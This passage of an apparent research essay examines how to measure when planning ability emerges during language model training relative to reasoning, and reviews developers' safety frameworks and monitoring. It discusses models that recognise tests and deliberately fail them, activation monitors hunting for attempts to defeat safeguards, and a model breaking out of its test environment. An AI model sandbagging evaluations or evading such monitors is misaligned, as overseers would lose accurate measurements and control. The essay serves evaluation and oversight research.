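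A model that recognises the tests might behave differently in them. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in responses that mentioned a test. If a model hid its planning ability in a similar way, the measured gap would be too long. Fine-tuning on correct answers should make it harder for a model to keep failing deliberately, and comparing results on exam-like and realistic versions of the tests would help to detect deliberate failure. The separate awareness tests would also help: if a model can plan at 400 billion tokens and shows no sign of recognising tests until 900 billion, there is little reason to suspect it was hiding anything at 400 billion.

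### What should count as non-agentic?

A model may fail to act as an agent only because it lacks tools, so the definition should set a limit on what it can do when people try hard to make it act. Call a checkpoint non-agentic if

- the lower end of the interval for its reasoning score is above a set floor, and
- the upper end of the interval for its planning score, using the best fine-tuning and scaffold available, is below a set ceiling.

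The non-agentic period is then the part of training when both conditions hold. This is stricter than requiring a positive gap, which compares when two scores pass the *same* threshold.

The ceiling has to be low because an agent can often try again. In case A, the model at 400 billion tokens solves 16% of the planning tasks. If it can make ten independent attempts at each task and check the results, it will succeed at least once about 83% of the time. With a success rate of 2%, that figure would be only 18%. If the floor for reasoning is 60% and the ceiling for planning is 5%, none of the checkpoints in case A is non-agentic, despite the gap of 400 billion tokens, because the model has already passed the planning ceiling by the time it reaches the reasoning floor.

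Showing that an ability is very low also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 1%, researchers need to see it fail about 300 tasks in a row. This limit applies only to the methods they tried. Someone may later find a better scaffold, so the label "non-agentic" should come with the test date and a list of the methods used.

### Do developers test for this during training?

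In its 2023 framework, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI once planned to evaluate frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", where effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms. In a 2-trillion-token run, that might mean tests at 250 billion, 500 billion, 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens. In case A, these tests would show reasoning passing 60% before planning, but the gap between them could be anything up to 750 billion tokens. The last interval is half the run, so an ability that emerged just after the third test could go unnoticed until the end.

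The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest capability level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that risk assessment "may take place" during development, which allows tests in the middle of a training run but doesn't commit OpenAI to them.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model. Tests that miss such failures in a finished model would probably miss them in a checkpoint too.

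In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "throughout all of training". It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

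Because this system looks for misconduct, it could easily miss a new planning ability in a model that was doing its assigned work, though it might well detect the same ability in a model that used it to break out of its test environment. It also would not show when planning began in pretraining, before the model had tools.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A measured gap, with its interval, would fit well in such a document. But OpenAI was still writing the framework, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places alignment tests under internal deployment and containment under research.

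More recently, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a safety threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity is another way of stating pretraining loss. Snell's results support using loss as a rough guide to when known abilities will appear. But loss falls smoothly while particular skills emerge suddenly, so it can't show which ability a model has just gained. It would work better as a trigger for running the matched tests.

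Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a system's capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation" among the features that call for stronger protections, so planning is relevant to it. But its deadlines depend on the calendar and on deployment. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskier internal ones. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A model could therefore learn to plan halfway through training without triggering either deadline, if nobody had deployed it.

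System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, have come closer to showing when awareness appears during training. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described grader awareness at the start of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's researchers tracked remarks about tests across o3's checkpoints. So developers can already detect awareness partway through training if they look for it. To detect planning, they would also have to run planning tests on checkpoints, and none of the measures described here guarantees that they will.

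### Who could run the study?

Outsiders can do most of the preparation now. They can write the paired tasks, time volunteers on them and try the fine-tuning and scaffolds on Olmo 3's checkpoints. One run isn't enough to estimate how much results vary between seeds, but it could reveal a gap so large that such variation is unlikely to explain it. The Pythia seeds could show how much the timing of the simplest reasoning tasks varies. Training five new 7-billion-parameter models would need a grant or a cooperative company, and the models might still be too weak at planning.

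Liu and colleagues suggest using their simple tasks to monitor whether a model in training is gaining abilities ahead of or behind schedule. If some easier skill reliably emerged shortly before planning in open models, developers could watch for that skill as a warning. The warning may not work for frontier models, since they train on much more data from agents.

Only developers can settle that, because outsiders lack their checkpoints and reinforcement learning records. Developers wouldn't have to release either. An outside group could supply sealed tests, and the developer could run them on saved checkpoints and return the scores. The outsiders would still have to trust the developer to use good scaffolds and report every result, unless they could watch the tests. Anthropic's policy already provides for external reviewers who see risk reports with few redactions and publish their comments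 within about a month. Those reviewers don't receive the checkpoints, but they could ask for the report to include scores from the middle of a training run.
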